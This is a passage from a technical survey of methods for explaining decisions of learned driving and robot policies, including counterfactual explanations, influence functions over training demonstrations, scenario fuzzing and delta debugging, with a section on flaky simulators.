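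It is also possible to keep the situation and look for the smallest change to the policy, much as the Tempe investigators considered other software in the same crash. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, call their method COUNTERPOL. It starts from a policy π₀ and a target R for the average total reward, and looks for the policy π that minimises

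|J(π) − R| + k D(π₀, π)

Here J(π) is the average total reward under π, k is a weight, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ.

One example was a simulated lunar lander whose policy earned an average reward of 50. With a target reward of 100, the altered policy descended more evenly and landed slightly further left, between the two flags. With a target of 0, it started very fast, fell freely and landed outside the flags. Comparing these versions shows which behaviors lowered the original policy's reward.

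COUNTERPOL does not guarantee the smallest change, however. To reach distant targets, it regularly resets π₀ to the latest version of the policy, so many small steps can add up to a large change. Deshmukh and colleagues also proved that if the target is the highest possible reward, their method is equivalent to a standard way of training policies. A variant for unequal treatment would replace the target reward with a requirement to stop for both buses, and the resulting policy would show what else has to change to meet that requirement. Deshmukh and colleagues did not test anything of this kind.

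### What people learn from counterfactuals

An explanation should help people predict what a policy will do. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested this with an agent that moved through four connected rooms. It usually succeeded from the room where it had trained and failed from the room used in the test. An exploring program led the agent to an unfamiliar place, and participants then watched what it did from there. These "counterfactuals" show behaviour in other reachable states, not minimal edits.

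After ten such videos, participants saw the agent in the test room and tried to pick its real behaviour from three options. They were right 36.38% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. With ten participants answering ten questions each, a group that guessed would do at least that well in roughly 30% of such studies.

The other groups did far worse than chance. Their videos never showed the room used in the test, and one of the wrong options was a policy that always succeeded there. Many people probably assumed an agent that did well in one room would do well in another. The counterfactual videos apparently helped people avoid that mistake without teaching them how the agent behaved. The table compares these results with user studies of OCTET and RACCER.

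| Study | Task | Correct with the tested method | Correct in the comparison groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost and colleagues | Pick the agent's behaviour from three videos | 36.38% | 4% with randomly chosen videos, 14.58% with videos of "critical" moments |
| Frost and colleagues | Predict success or failure | 69.04% | 63.15% and 64.11% |
| Zemni and colleagues | Predict the decision on a new image | 70% | 52.5% without counterfactuals |
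| Zemni and colleagues | Notice a planted flaw | 65% | 0% without counterfactuals |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | Predict the agent's action | 76.19% | 70.94% with another method's counterfactuals |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | Choose the agent that suits a stated goal | 53.17% | 58.62% with another method's counterfactuals |

The OCTET study provides the best evidence for counterfactuals. Zemni and colleagues deliberately trained a network so that a car on the left could affect whether it predicted that a right turn was possible. Two groups of 20 people saw the same kind of images and decisions, but only one group also saw edited versions. In that group, 65% mentioned the left side when they described in their own words what they had understood, and nobody in the other group did. This task is close to an investigator's, which is to find a spurious cue that nobody suspected. Even so, about a third of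 the people who saw the edits did not mention the cue.

People did worse when they had to judge an agent's general tendencies. The differences in predicting success and in choosing between agents were not statistically significant. Each counterfactual concerns one decision, and people seem to find it hard to generalise from a few counterfactuals to a policy's overall behaviour.

### Many counterfactuals for one decision

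A decision can have many counterfactuals, and a method that reports only one may make the network's reasoning look simpler than it is. In one OCTET example, a network predicted that a car could go left. Either moving a yellow car further left or adding a double line to the road reversed the prediction, and neither edit is more the reason for it than the other. Jacob and colleagues acknowledged this problem for complex scenes and added that even with a complete list of counterfactuals, users would still have to work out which ones matter.

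One reply is that several answers are appropriate because the network depends on several things. The more useful reply is to let the user choose what may change. Jacob and colleagues searched over the traffic light alone, and so answered whether the light was enough by itself. This approach works better for an engineer who already has a suspicion than for one who doesn't know where to look. A failed search also proves little, because the search may have missed a suitable edit or the generator may have been unable to draw it. None of these image generators could have revealed that the Carnegie Mellon planner was relying on its acceleration reading, because that reading isn't part of the picture.

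### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that is too slight for a person to notice but makes a network give a different answer. It therefore satisfies the bare definition of a counterfactual explanation. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) argued that the two are formally equivalent and that the difference lies in meaning. "The light was green" describes something in the street, but a person could not recognise anything in a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels.

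The generator can draw only realistic scenes, which removes most adversarial noise, but a realistic change can still trick the network. The green gleams on the facades were visible and plausible, yet they changed the decision much as an adversarial pattern would. The generator makes such a change visible, but a person still has to judge whether it is a good reason to stop or go.

A method that allows only visible, meaningful edits can give the wrong explanation for why a policy treated two cases differently. If two real situations differ only in some imperceptible way, such as the walking figure's starting angles, that difference is the correct explanation, and the method will miss it. It may instead produce a clear, plausible change that had nothing to do with the case.

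### A feature that both scenes shared

A counterfactual explanation answers the alternative question, not the congruent one. It compares one real scene with an invented one, which may have little in common with the second real scene.

Suppose a car drives past one school bus and waits for another. A search on the first scene finds that the car would have waited if the bus's red lights had been twice as bright. That can be true, but if the second bus's lights were no brighter than the first's, brightness fails Lipton's difference condition and cannot explain why the car waited there. The real difference might be a parked van or the angle of the stop arm. The search did not return either because changing the brightness was a smaller edit.

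Some older methods compared an image with real images that had received the other decision. Jacob and colleagues objected that the results are hard to interpret when the two pictures differ in many ways. Generators solved that problem by changing only a few things at a time, but they replaced the real second case with an invented one. An engineer who has recordings of both buses can restrict the search to features that differ between the two scenes, and change each one only to its value in the second scene.

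## Influence functions applied to a robot taking books from a shelf

A counterfactual scene can show that a network depends on a spurious cue, but not where it learned to do so. If the network was trained on demonstrations, they are probably the source. An influence function estimates how a result would change if one training example had more or less weight, so it can identify the examples that contributed most to a decision. The calculation requires the training data and the network's parameters, which an investigator with only a video does not have.

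Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017 (*Under the Influence*, 2026). *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) extended them to robots. In one experiment, a robot had to take a book from a shelf after learning from demonstrations that contained a spurious cue. The experimenters had added the cue themselves, so they knew that a good explanation should include it.

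### Reweighting one training example

Let ℓ(z, θ) be the error that a network with parameters θ makes on training example z. The goal of training is to find the parameters θ* that minimise the average error L(θ) over all n examples. We derive the influence of one example on some quantity f(θ), such as the probability of an action, in three steps.

First, give example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ) instead. The best parameters now depend on ε. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

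∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Second, find how fast the parameters move as ε grows from zero. Differentiating the equation at ε = 0 gives H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average error L. It describes how sharply L curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the parameter change large in directions where L is nearly flat and small where L curves sharply.

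Third, multiply by the gradient of f to see how that movement changes the quantity of interest:

df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so removing it means setting ε to −1/n. The estimated change in f is then −1/n times the influence.

A model with one parameter shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the training examples are the numbers 0, 0 and 3, and the error on an example z is ½(θ − z)². The best θ is their average, 1. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the example 3 is 1 − 3 = −2, so the influence of that example on θ is 2. The formula predicts that removing it will change θ by −2/3, but the average actually falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The formula extrapolates in a straight line from the slope at ε = 0, which is inaccurate when one example makes up a third of the data. With 120 examples, the estimate would be less than 1% too small.

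### From single actions to whole runs

A robot's designers usually care whether it completes the task. Let R be 1 for a successful run and −1 for a failed one, and let J be the average of R over many runs. The three steps apply to J as they do to any other quantity, except that nobody can calculate its gradient directly, because J depends on how books slide and fall and the experimenters have no formula for that.

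Agia and colleagues avoided the problem with a standard device from reinforcement learning. The probability of a run is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability that the policy chooses each action, and the probability that the world responds as it did. Only the first kind depends on θ. When one takes the logarithm and differentiates, the world's part disappears, leaving

∇J = average over runs of [ R × Σ ∇log π(a′|s′) ]

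where the sum covers every state s′ and action a′ in the run. Putting this into the influence formula gives the influence of a whole demonstration:

average over runs of [ (R/T) × Σ Σ I(s′, a′; s, a) ]

T is the number of steps in the demonstration, and I is the influence of one demonstrated step (s, a) on the log-probability of one action in the run. The double sum covers every pairing of a demonstrated step with an action in the run. A demonstration scores highly if extra weight on it would make the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. Agia and colleagues proved that the formula is exact for a small change in weight if training has reached a true minimum.

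Agia and colleagues' formula takes the closed loop into account because it starts from the results of whole runs. It requires only a record of whether each run succeeded, not of what the robot should have done. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) instead scores robot demonstrations by their effect on prediction error in held-out data, which is easier to calculate but may not match success on the task.

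Their experiments did not use the log-probability of an action, as the proof does, because it is hard to calculate for the robot's diffusion policy, which produces actions by removing noise. When the training error was used instead, the demonstrated steps with the highest scores rarely resembled the actions they were supposed to explain. Agia and colleagues therefore used the squared size of the noise that the network predicts. Other researchers had found that this substitute agreed better with retraining in image generators, but the proof does not cover it.

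### A white background and a stacked book

The robot arm had to pull a target book from a shelf. A horizontal pull was enough if the book stood alone, but if another book lay on top, the robot had to pull vertically to stop the upper book from falling. All 120 demonstrations were successful.

| Demonstrations | Book on top | Background | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | White | Horizontal |
| 20 | Yes | White | Vertical |
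| 40 | Yes | Dark | Vertical |

The right rule, "pull vertically if a book lies on top", fits all 120, but the wrong rule, "pull horizontally if the background is white", also fits 100 of them. A network that learned some mixture of the two would make few errors in training.

In the test, the background stayed white, while the number and position of other books varied slightly. The original policy succeeded in 44% of 25 runs. It often pulled horizontally even though a book lay on top, and the upper book fell. Agia and colleagues used 25 runs to score the demonstrations, filtered out half of them and trained a new policy on the rest. The new policy succeeded in 84% of 25 runs. Demonstrations of the horizontal pull in front of a white background had received low scores, so filtering left a more balanced set.

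The rise from 11 successes to 21 is unlikely to be luck in the runs, because two equally good policies would differ by that much in fewer than one in a hundred such comparisons. Chance in training could still explain part of the rise, since another policy trained on the same demonstrations might have done better or worse.

The experiment gives stronger evidence about which demonstrations did the harm than about which of their features caused it. Every horizontal demonstration had a white background and no book on top, so removing many of them would make a policy pull horizontally less often, whichever cue it had been using. The method only ranks demonstrations, and a person has to notice what the low-scoring ones share. Here the experimenters knew what to look for. Hanging a dark cloth behind a stacked book would test directly whether the background matters, by showing whether the original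 policy then pulls vertically. Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), presents the method as a way to interpret policies as well as improve them, but interpretation requires this extra step.

### Why a classifier pointed to the stacked book

An earlier method, Demo-SCORE, also starts from successful and failed runs. It trains a classifier to tell the states in successful runs from those in failed ones, then keeps the demonstrations whose states look most like those in successful runs. In the bookshelf task, it appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book.

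The policy may tend to pull horizontally at any white shelf, which works when the target book stands alone and fails when another book lies on top. If so, the stacked book separates failed runs from successful ones very well. The background was white in every run, so it does not separate them at all, and a classifier trained on those runs gains no accuracy by using it.

Lipton's difference condition supports the classifier on why one white-shelf run failed and another succeeded, because the stacked book was present in the failures and absent from the successes. The background explains something else, which is why the robot pulls a stacked book horizontally at a white shelf and vertically at a dark one. Those two cases are nearly identical, because the colour behind a book gives no reason to pull it differently.

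Using the classifier's answer to choose training data, as Demo-SCORE does, would remove the demonstrations with a stacked book. These are the only ones that show the vertical pull, so removing them would strengthen the link between white backgrounds and horizontal pulls. Influence scores avoid this mistake because they compare the robot's actions with the demonstrated actions, rather than successful scenes with failed ones.

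Methods that judge demonstrations by their quality also favoured the horizontal pull on this task, because it varied less between demonstrations, and they barely improved success.

### A box whose weight had shifted

In another experiment by Agia and colleagues, called TuckBox, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. In 80 of the 120 demonstrations a person slid the bin into place, and in the other 40 the robot first picked it up and moved it in front of the receptacle. For the test, the experimenters changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but didn't change how the bin looked.

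The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. Demo-SCORE could not run because it needs some successes to compare with the failures. Influence scores need only one kind of outcome, and they linked the failures to the sliding demonstrations. Policies trained on the reweighted selection succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

The policy failed at the two tasks for different reasons. On the bookshelf, it responded to something visible that should not have affected its action. In the bin task, the camera could not show an important difference between the old bin and the new one. The policy therefore took the same action for both, as any policy with only that camera would have to, and got different results. Nothing was wrong with the sliding demonstrations when people recorded them.

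However, low scores looked much the same in both cases. An engineer who read only the ranking would learn that sliding demonstrations had led to failure, but not that the bin's weight had shifted. The scores identify the part of the training data behind an action, but someone has to examine the bin to find out whether the action failed because the policy had learned a bad rule or because the world had changed.

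### Asking about two situations at once

Influence functions can address a congruent question if the quantity f compares the two situations. Take one action a and two situations s₁ and s₂, and let

f(θ) = log π(a|s₁) − log π(a|s₂)

For the bookshelf, a is the horizontal pull, s₁ is a stacked book at a white shelf and s₂ is the same stack at a dark shelf. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so a demonstration's influence on f is its influence on the action in s₁ minus its influence on the action in s₂. A demonstration that makes the pull more likely by the same amount in both situations therefore has zero influence on f. The difference condition similarly excludes causes common to both cases.

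This adaptation of the method appears to be untested. The closest tested method is in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022), which takes a language model's wrong sentence and a corrected version. For each training example, it subtracts the influence on the corrected sentence from the influence on the wrong one. Both sentences answer the same input, so this addresses an alternative question, namely why the model wrote one sentence rather than the other.

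The following numbers are invented to show how to read the scores. Each is the amount by which the log-probability of pulling a stacked book horizontally would change if a group of demonstrations had extra weight.

| Group given extra weight | At a white shelf | At a dark shelf | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal pull, white, no book on top | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Vertical pull, white, book on top | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
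| Vertical pull, dark, book on top | −0.3 | −0.8 | +0.5 |

The first group of demonstrations widens the gap between the two shelves, as expected. The third group also widens it, even though its demonstrations are faultless, because they teach the vertical pull mainly against a dark background. Deleting them would narrow the gap by making the robot worse at the dark shelf. The second group narrows the gap, so the sensible remedy is to record more vertical pulls against a white background. A high score on f therefore identifies demonstrations that contribute to unequal treatment, but they should not always be removed.

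Logarithms can also mislead here, because a rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1. f can therefore be large even when the robot would almost never take the action in either situation, so an engineer should check the probabilities themselves first. If the complaint is about results rather than a single action, f could be the average result from s₁ minus the average result from s₂, with CUPID's formula applied to runs from each, though that version is also untested.

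### How accurate the scores are

The derivation works best for convex problems, in which the average error has a single valley. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) describes influence functions as an accurate approximation to retraining in that case. Neural networks usually violate the derivation's assumptions, as *Under the Influence* points out. Their error has many valleys and long flat stretches, training often stops before it reaches a minimum, and the Hessian may have no inverse. Agia and colleagues assumed that the formula was well defined, compressed each gradient to 4,000 numbers, and used the compressed gradients to approximate the Hessian.

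Removing many examples at once adds another error. CUPID adds up the scores of individual demonstrations, as if each one's effect did not depend on the others. If two demonstrations are almost identical, deleting one may change nothing, because the policy can still learn the same skill from the other, but deleting both could remove the skill entirely. The sum of their two small scores would underestimate that loss. For the bookshelf task, the experimenters filtered out half the data, far more than the tiny change in weight that the proof assumes.

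The scores also depend on how many runs the engineer has watched. In simulation, CUPID's rankings settled after about 25 to 50 runs on two simpler tasks and 50 to 100 on a task that needed two arms. The experiments on the real robot used 25. Agia and colleagues reasonably argue that a rough ranking is enough to choose data, but explaining one failure requires accurate scores for particular demonstrations. Retraining the network from a different random start can change those scores. *f-INE* (2025) reduced this variation by 64% on average compared with LESS, an established method for language models, though its comparison used only three training runs.

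The most convincing check is to remove the examples in question, retrain the policy and measure the result. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) recommends judging any method of choosing demonstrations this way, and warns that a single attempt with one of the methods it tested might produce a policy no better than the one trained on the contaminated data. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026) used ten training runs for each condition because too few runs can support confident claims in the wrong direction. The bookshelf result passed the retraining check, but on a much smaller scale.

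### Many policies, large policies and sets of demonstrations

In *DataMIL*, Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) build retraining into the method. In one version, they train policies on many random subsets of the data and measure how well each policy does. They then fit a score to every training example so that the scores in each subset add up as closely as possible to the measured result. This avoids the Hessian and needs no assumption about valleys, but it requires many training runs. Another version needs less computation and differentiates through the whole training process.

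Dass and colleagues usually measured a policy by its error on held-out demonstrations, which avoided thousands of test runs on the robot. On one simulated task, a policy trained on data chosen this way succeeded only slightly less often than one trained on data chosen by actual runs, and about seven times as often as one trained on all the data. Across 50 simulated tasks, the method did 10% better than the best earlier ones. Scores for single examples were noisy, so they grouped neighbouring steps together, which made the scores more stable but less detailed. The version with many policies would suit a congruent question, which asks why a policy treats two similar cases differently. An engineer could measure the difference in treatment in each retrained policy and fit the scores to that, though this too is untested.

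Influence functions are also harder to apply to large policies. CUPID's policies had about 24 million parameters, whereas general-purpose robot policies have billions. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a better way to compress the gradients and kept only the main directions of the Hessian, which cut the calculation for 50 tasks from 8,054.6 hours of processor time to 25.7. A policy trained on the best-scoring half of the demonstrations succeeded in 43.36% of simulated runs under standard conditions and 17.30% when conditions varied at random. A policy trained on all the demonstrations succeeded in 43.42% and 15.44%, respectively.

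On six real tasks, Xu and colleagues used the scores to choose which two thirds of the data to keep and reached 68.0% success, compared with 60.0% for all the data and 50.0% for a random two thirds. Each figure comes from 150 runs. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 68% and 60% about one time in seven, so the improvement over the full data is uncertain. The improvement over random selection is much clearer and is better evidence that the scores carry information.

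*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses near-duplicate demonstrations. It keeps each demonstration's estimated effect on each run separate, instead of adding the effects into one score at the outset. Two demonstrations can have the same total while supporting different runs. TUCO prioritizes demonstrations that have a high total and also support runs that the current selection supports poorly.

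In the real-robot test, each method chose 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations to combine with ten real ones. The table gives the average success over three tasks, with 40 trials per task.

| How the simulated demonstrations were chosen | Success |
|---|---|
| TUCO | 85.8% |
| CUPID | 73.3% |
| DataMIL | 62.5% |
| All 1,200 used | 25.8% |
| Random 600 | 25.8% |

In simulation, the gain over CUPID's ranking was much smaller, averaging 2.1 percentage points overall and 3.0 when the budget allowed at most a quarter of the data. Interactions between demonstrations therefore matter, but most of the benefit over random choice comes from the individual scores. For explaining unequal treatment, the separate record for each run may be more useful than the selection, because an engineer could compare the demonstrations that supported a run in one situation with those that supported a run in the other.

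### Policies that produce their own training data

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed set of demonstrations. Each experience changes both the policy and the experiences that follow, so removing one record from the first hour of training would, strictly speaking, change every later record.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) handles this by explaining one round of training at a time, within which the data are fixed. The method scores a record by how closely its change to the parameters points in the direction that would raise a chosen quantity, such as log π(a|s) for one action in one state. The calculation leaves out the Hessian.

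One of their examples was a simulated car learning to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had turned out well or another action had turned out badly, almost regardless of the traffic. Later, they came from situations like the one in question, with a vehicle close ahead. Near the end, most influence scores were close to zero and dominated by noise. An engineer who looks only at the last round of training could therefore miss the experiences that formed the behaviour.

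Hu and colleagues matched ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds by filtering out harmful records. In many of these records from a grid-world game, the training algorithm had wrongly estimated that a poor action was better than average or a good one worse. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so we cannot tell from a high score what would have happened without the record.

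*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tried to supply that meaning by following a record's effect through later rounds of training. In a simulated moon landing, some records that seemed harmful within their own round helped in the long run. The researchers checked the scores by retraining without subsets of the data. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.19 for a simulated four-legged robot and 0.22 for a running one, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later training. The check covered only two consecutive rounds.

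Even with correlations that low, filtering by these scores let Liu and colleagues reach the same performance with 42.8% less newly collected experience on average. Filtering works if the removed records are harmful on balance, and errors in individual scores partly cancel out. An explanation of why a policy acted differently in two situations usually rests on a few records, so errors are less likely to cancel. An engineer should therefore treat the highest-scoring examples as possible causes, and retrain without them before concluding that they caused the difference.

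## Scenario fuzzing of driving software

In scenario fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer repeatedly alters simulated traffic scenarios to look for ones where the car breaks a rule. This requires only a copy of the driving software and a simulator to run it in, whereas influence functions require the training data and the network's parameters.

Engineers use fuzzers to find faults, but fuzzers also produce pairs of nearly identical scenarios. If a car drives safely through one scenario and crashes in a slightly altered copy, the engineer has a complete list of what changed. Nobody has such a list for a car's encounters with two school buses in Austin. Unlike a test on an edited street image, fuzzing also lets the car keep driving after the change, so the comparison covers the closed loop, in which the car's actions affect what it senses next.

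### The fuzzing loop

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *DriveFuzz*, built a fuzzer that works with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It repeats six steps:

1. Choose a seed scenario, which consists of a map, a starting point and a destination.
2. Mutate it by adding or altering vehicles, pedestrians, weather and slippery patches of road.
3. Simulate the drive, with the software under test controlling one car.
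4. Check for violations, such as a collision, a traffic offence or a car that gets stuck.
5. If there was no violation, score the quality of the driving. Harsh acceleration, for example, counts against it.
6. Use the score to steer the next mutation towards scenarios in which the car drives worse.

Kim and colleagues found 33 new bugs: 17 in the open-source driving system Autoware, 13 in the driver that comes with CARLA and three in CARLA itself. The fuzzer controls only the scenario and measures only the car's movements, so it can test a single neural network as well as a system built from modules. Engineers still have to work out what caused the violations it finds.

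### A graph of scenes, actions and violations

In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added an estimate of which surrounding vehicles affect the car. Their program, Causal-Fuzzer, tested Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in the LGSVL simulator.

After each drive, the program describes every recorded moment with 39 variables, each either 0 or 1. It divides the area around the car into eight sectors and four rings, and 32 variables record which of the resulting areas contain another vehicle. Five more record whether the car is accelerating, slowing down, turning left, turning right or holding steady. The last two record a collision caused by the car and a collision caused by another vehicle. The program then fits this equation to the data:

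xᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ + eᵢ

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of an arrow from variable j to variable i, and eᵢ is noise. The arrows form a graph that links the scene to the car's actions, and both to violations. In one drive, a vehicle at the front right, a vehicle at the rear right and the car's own acceleration all had arrows leading to a collision. The car had tried to accelerate out of the gap between the two vehicles, and the one behind caused a crash.

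The program adds up the strengths of all the arrows leading out of an area, for example 0.54 + 0.09 + 0.11 = 0.74. A vehicle's estimated effect is the average of these totals over the areas it occupied during the drive. If it spent half the drive in an area with a total of 0.74 and half in one with 0.43, its effect is 0.585. In one scenario, a vehicle in the next lane had an effect of 0.73 and an oncoming vehicle 0.04. Half the time the program mutates the scenario at random, and otherwise it alters each vehicle with a probability proportional to its effect, here 95% and 5%. It also keeps scenarios whose graphs differ from earlier ones, to vary the search.

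The table compares Causal-Fuzzer with random mutation and two earlier fuzzers. The figures are averages over four traffic situations, with two ten-hour runs of each.

| | Random | AV-Fuzzer | DoppelTest | Causal-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 7.5 | 36.4 | 42.4 | 98.4 |
| Distinct combinations of scene, action and violation | 5.6 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 12.9 |
| Scenarios tried before the first violation | 78.8 | 93.4 | 71.5 | 32.1 |

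Tang and colleagues reported a 134% increase in the variety of violations over DoppelTest, but the increase over AV-Fuzzer, which found more variety than DoppelTest, is about 91%. Two runs per situation are too few to show how much luck contributed. Still, the estimated effects do seem to help the search, because the number of violations fell to 52.6 when the program chose vehicles at random.

The same estimates are much weaker as explanations, because the program calculates them from recorded drives without changing anything in them. If cars tend to brake at junctions and junctions tend to have vehicles on the left, the graph may contain an arrow from those vehicles to braking even if they have no effect on it. The method also assumes linear effects and continuous noise, although all 39 variables are 0 or 1. Tang and colleagues checked that the graphs fitted the recorded data and that the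 effects changed little when they removed some of the data, but a spurious arrow could pass both checks. Deleting the vehicles on the left from a scenario and running it again would test their effect directly.

### Starting from a known failure

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) takes a failure found by the fuzzer DriveFuzz and varies the scenario while trying to keep the same root cause. A language model receives the scenario, the type of violation and the records from just before the violation. It then proposes a "root-cause pattern", which lists who was involved, how they interacted, what violation followed and what has to stay the same. The model also suggests changes to traffic, route or weather based on this pattern, and rule-based code turns them into scenarios for Autoware in CARLA.

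Each new scenario gets one of four results:

- Invalid: the scenario cannot run, or does not run reliably.
- No failure: the car commits no relevant violation.
- Different failure: there is a violation, but it does not match the original pattern.
- Same root cause: the violation is compatible with the original one, and the records are consistent with the pattern.

The same violation can have different causes, as the Waymo incidents showed, so a repeated collision is not enough to establish the last result. The program can also drift to a different violation. In one test, the car originally hit a road user in its path, but a language model given only the scenario and the type of violation produced a scenario in which the car ran a red light.

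For the main test, Cao and colleagues chose 30 of the 169 failures that DriveFuzz had found in 1,000 runs. Six language models each produced two scenarios per failure, one with the root-cause pattern and one without it. Two doctoral students helped judge the results from videos and logs.

| Judgement | With the pattern | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause strictly preserved | 65 | 53 |
| Partly preserved, or a boundary case | 34 | 27 |
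| Not preserved | 81 | 100 |

The difference in strict successes, 65 against 53, is not statistically significant (p = 0.104). It is significant if boundary cases are included, 99 against 80 (p = 0.011). This result is probably less certain than it looks, because the calculation treats all 180 scenarios as independent although six come from each failure. Cao and colleagues do not report how often the two students agreed. Nine of the 30 failures had no strict success at first, and four more rounds of attempts produced strict successes for three of them.

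"Root cause" here means a description of how the road users interacted, not a fault in Autoware's code. It is also a hypothesis, because the language model inferred it from records. The "no failure" results may be the most useful for explaining unequal treatment, since in each one the car handled a close variant of a failing scenario without a relevant violation. But the variant may differ from the original in several ways, and somebody still has to find out which differences mattered.

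### Halving the differences

Delta debugging, a method by Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt, does this systematically. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) explain in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* that it removes large parts of a failing input, then smaller ones, and keeps any reduced version that still fails. It stops when removing any single part would make the failure disappear. In their example, a small rover leaves its track at the 17th recorded point of a drive. The rover still fails if it starts from the 14th point but not from the 15th, so an engineer has four points to examine instead of 17.

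To compare a safe scenario with a failing one, an engineer can search through the differences between them. The search starts with the safe scenario, adds groups of differences from the failing one, and shrinks any group that is enough to cause the failure.

Suppose a car stops for one simulated school bus but drives past another, and the two scenarios differ in eight ways. The car drives past only if a van is parked beside the bus (difference 3) and the sun is low (difference 6), but the engineer does not know this. The table shows the main steps of the search for these two differences.

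| Differences added to the safe scenario | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Stops |
| 5 to 8 | Stops |
| 3 to 8 | Drives past |
| 3 to 6 | Drives past |
| 3, 5 and 6 | Drives past |
| 3 and 6 | Drives past |
| 3 alone | Stops |
| 6 alone | Stops |

The full search takes 16 simulations, instead of the 256 needed to test every combination. It shows that adding both the van and the low sun to the safe scenario makes the car drive past, but adding either one alone does not. This is much better evidence than a graph fitted to recorded drives, because the engineer changed the conditions and observed the result. Both differences also meet Lipton's condition.

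However, the answer depends on where the search starts. An engineer who starts from the failing scenario and looks for the smallest repair will find that removing either the van or the low sun is enough. If either condition could cause the failure by itself, the engineer would have to remove both.

| How the causes combine | Smallest change that makes the safe scenario fail | Smallest change that makes the failing scenario safe |
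|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | Add both | Remove either one |
| Either is enough | Add either one | Remove both |

The second row is like the forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started. A search from the safe scenario would report only the van or only the sun, whichever it tried first, but removing that one from the failing scenario would not prevent the failure. Searching from both the safe and the failing scenarios distinguishes the two rows.

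Even then, there may be other explanations, or smaller ones. Two of the remaining differences might cancel each other out, so that removing either one prevents the failure but removing both does not. The search also does not show how much the van and the sun each contributed to the failure. Some combinations, such as a low sun at midday, cannot be simulated sensibly.

### Searching for the boundary

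A van is either there or not, but speeds and distances have values in between. If x₀ is the list of such numbers in the safe scenario and x₁ the list in the failing one, the scenarios on the line between them are

x(t) = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

with t running from 0 to 1. The engineer repeatedly simulates the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends have different outcomes, as in the proof that a switching point must exist. Ten simulations shrink the gap between the safe and failing scenarios to less than a thousandth of its original size.

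For example, an oncoming car might travel at 8 m/s from 40 metres away in the safe scenario, and at 12 m/s from 28 metres away in the failing one. Halving the gap between them ten times leaves a safe scenario and a failing one that differ by about 0.004 m/s and one centimetre. The engineer then knows where the outcome changes, and can check whether either action would be safe there.

Speed and distance changed together in the search, so the engineer has to vary each one separately near the boundary to find out which was responsible. A different safe scenario would give a different line and probably a different crossing point. The outcome may also change several times along one line, but the search would find only one of those changes.

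### Flaky simulators

Ordinary delta debugging and boundary search assume that a scenario always has the same outcome. But driving simulators often produce flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail although nothing in them has changed.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a learned policy that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. In 96 scenarios (43.6%), the results were flaky, meaning that the number of violations of some type varied between runs. A scenario could therefore be flaky even if the car crashed in every run, for example if it hit one vehicle in some runs and two in others. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, three of 1,000 scenarios were flaky with a different learned policy.

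Osikowicz and colleagues traced most of the variation to how the simulators set up a scenario. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, two runs diverged within the first three sensor readings. Small differences then grew. In one scenario, another vehicle cut in ahead of the car in some runs, causing a severe crash, and arrived slightly later in others, causing a milder one. Likely causes of the initial differences include rounding errors and tasks that the computer runs in a varying order. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) also identified collisions and a heavily loaded computer as major contributors to variation in CARLA.

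In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found that, over ten runs, 40% of tests of an earlier version of TransFuser switched between pass and fail on lane-keeping. For Pylot, a system built from modules, 1.2% did so on lane-keeping and 6% on keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. They also watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, so most of the variation could not be dismissed as physically impossible simulator behaviour.

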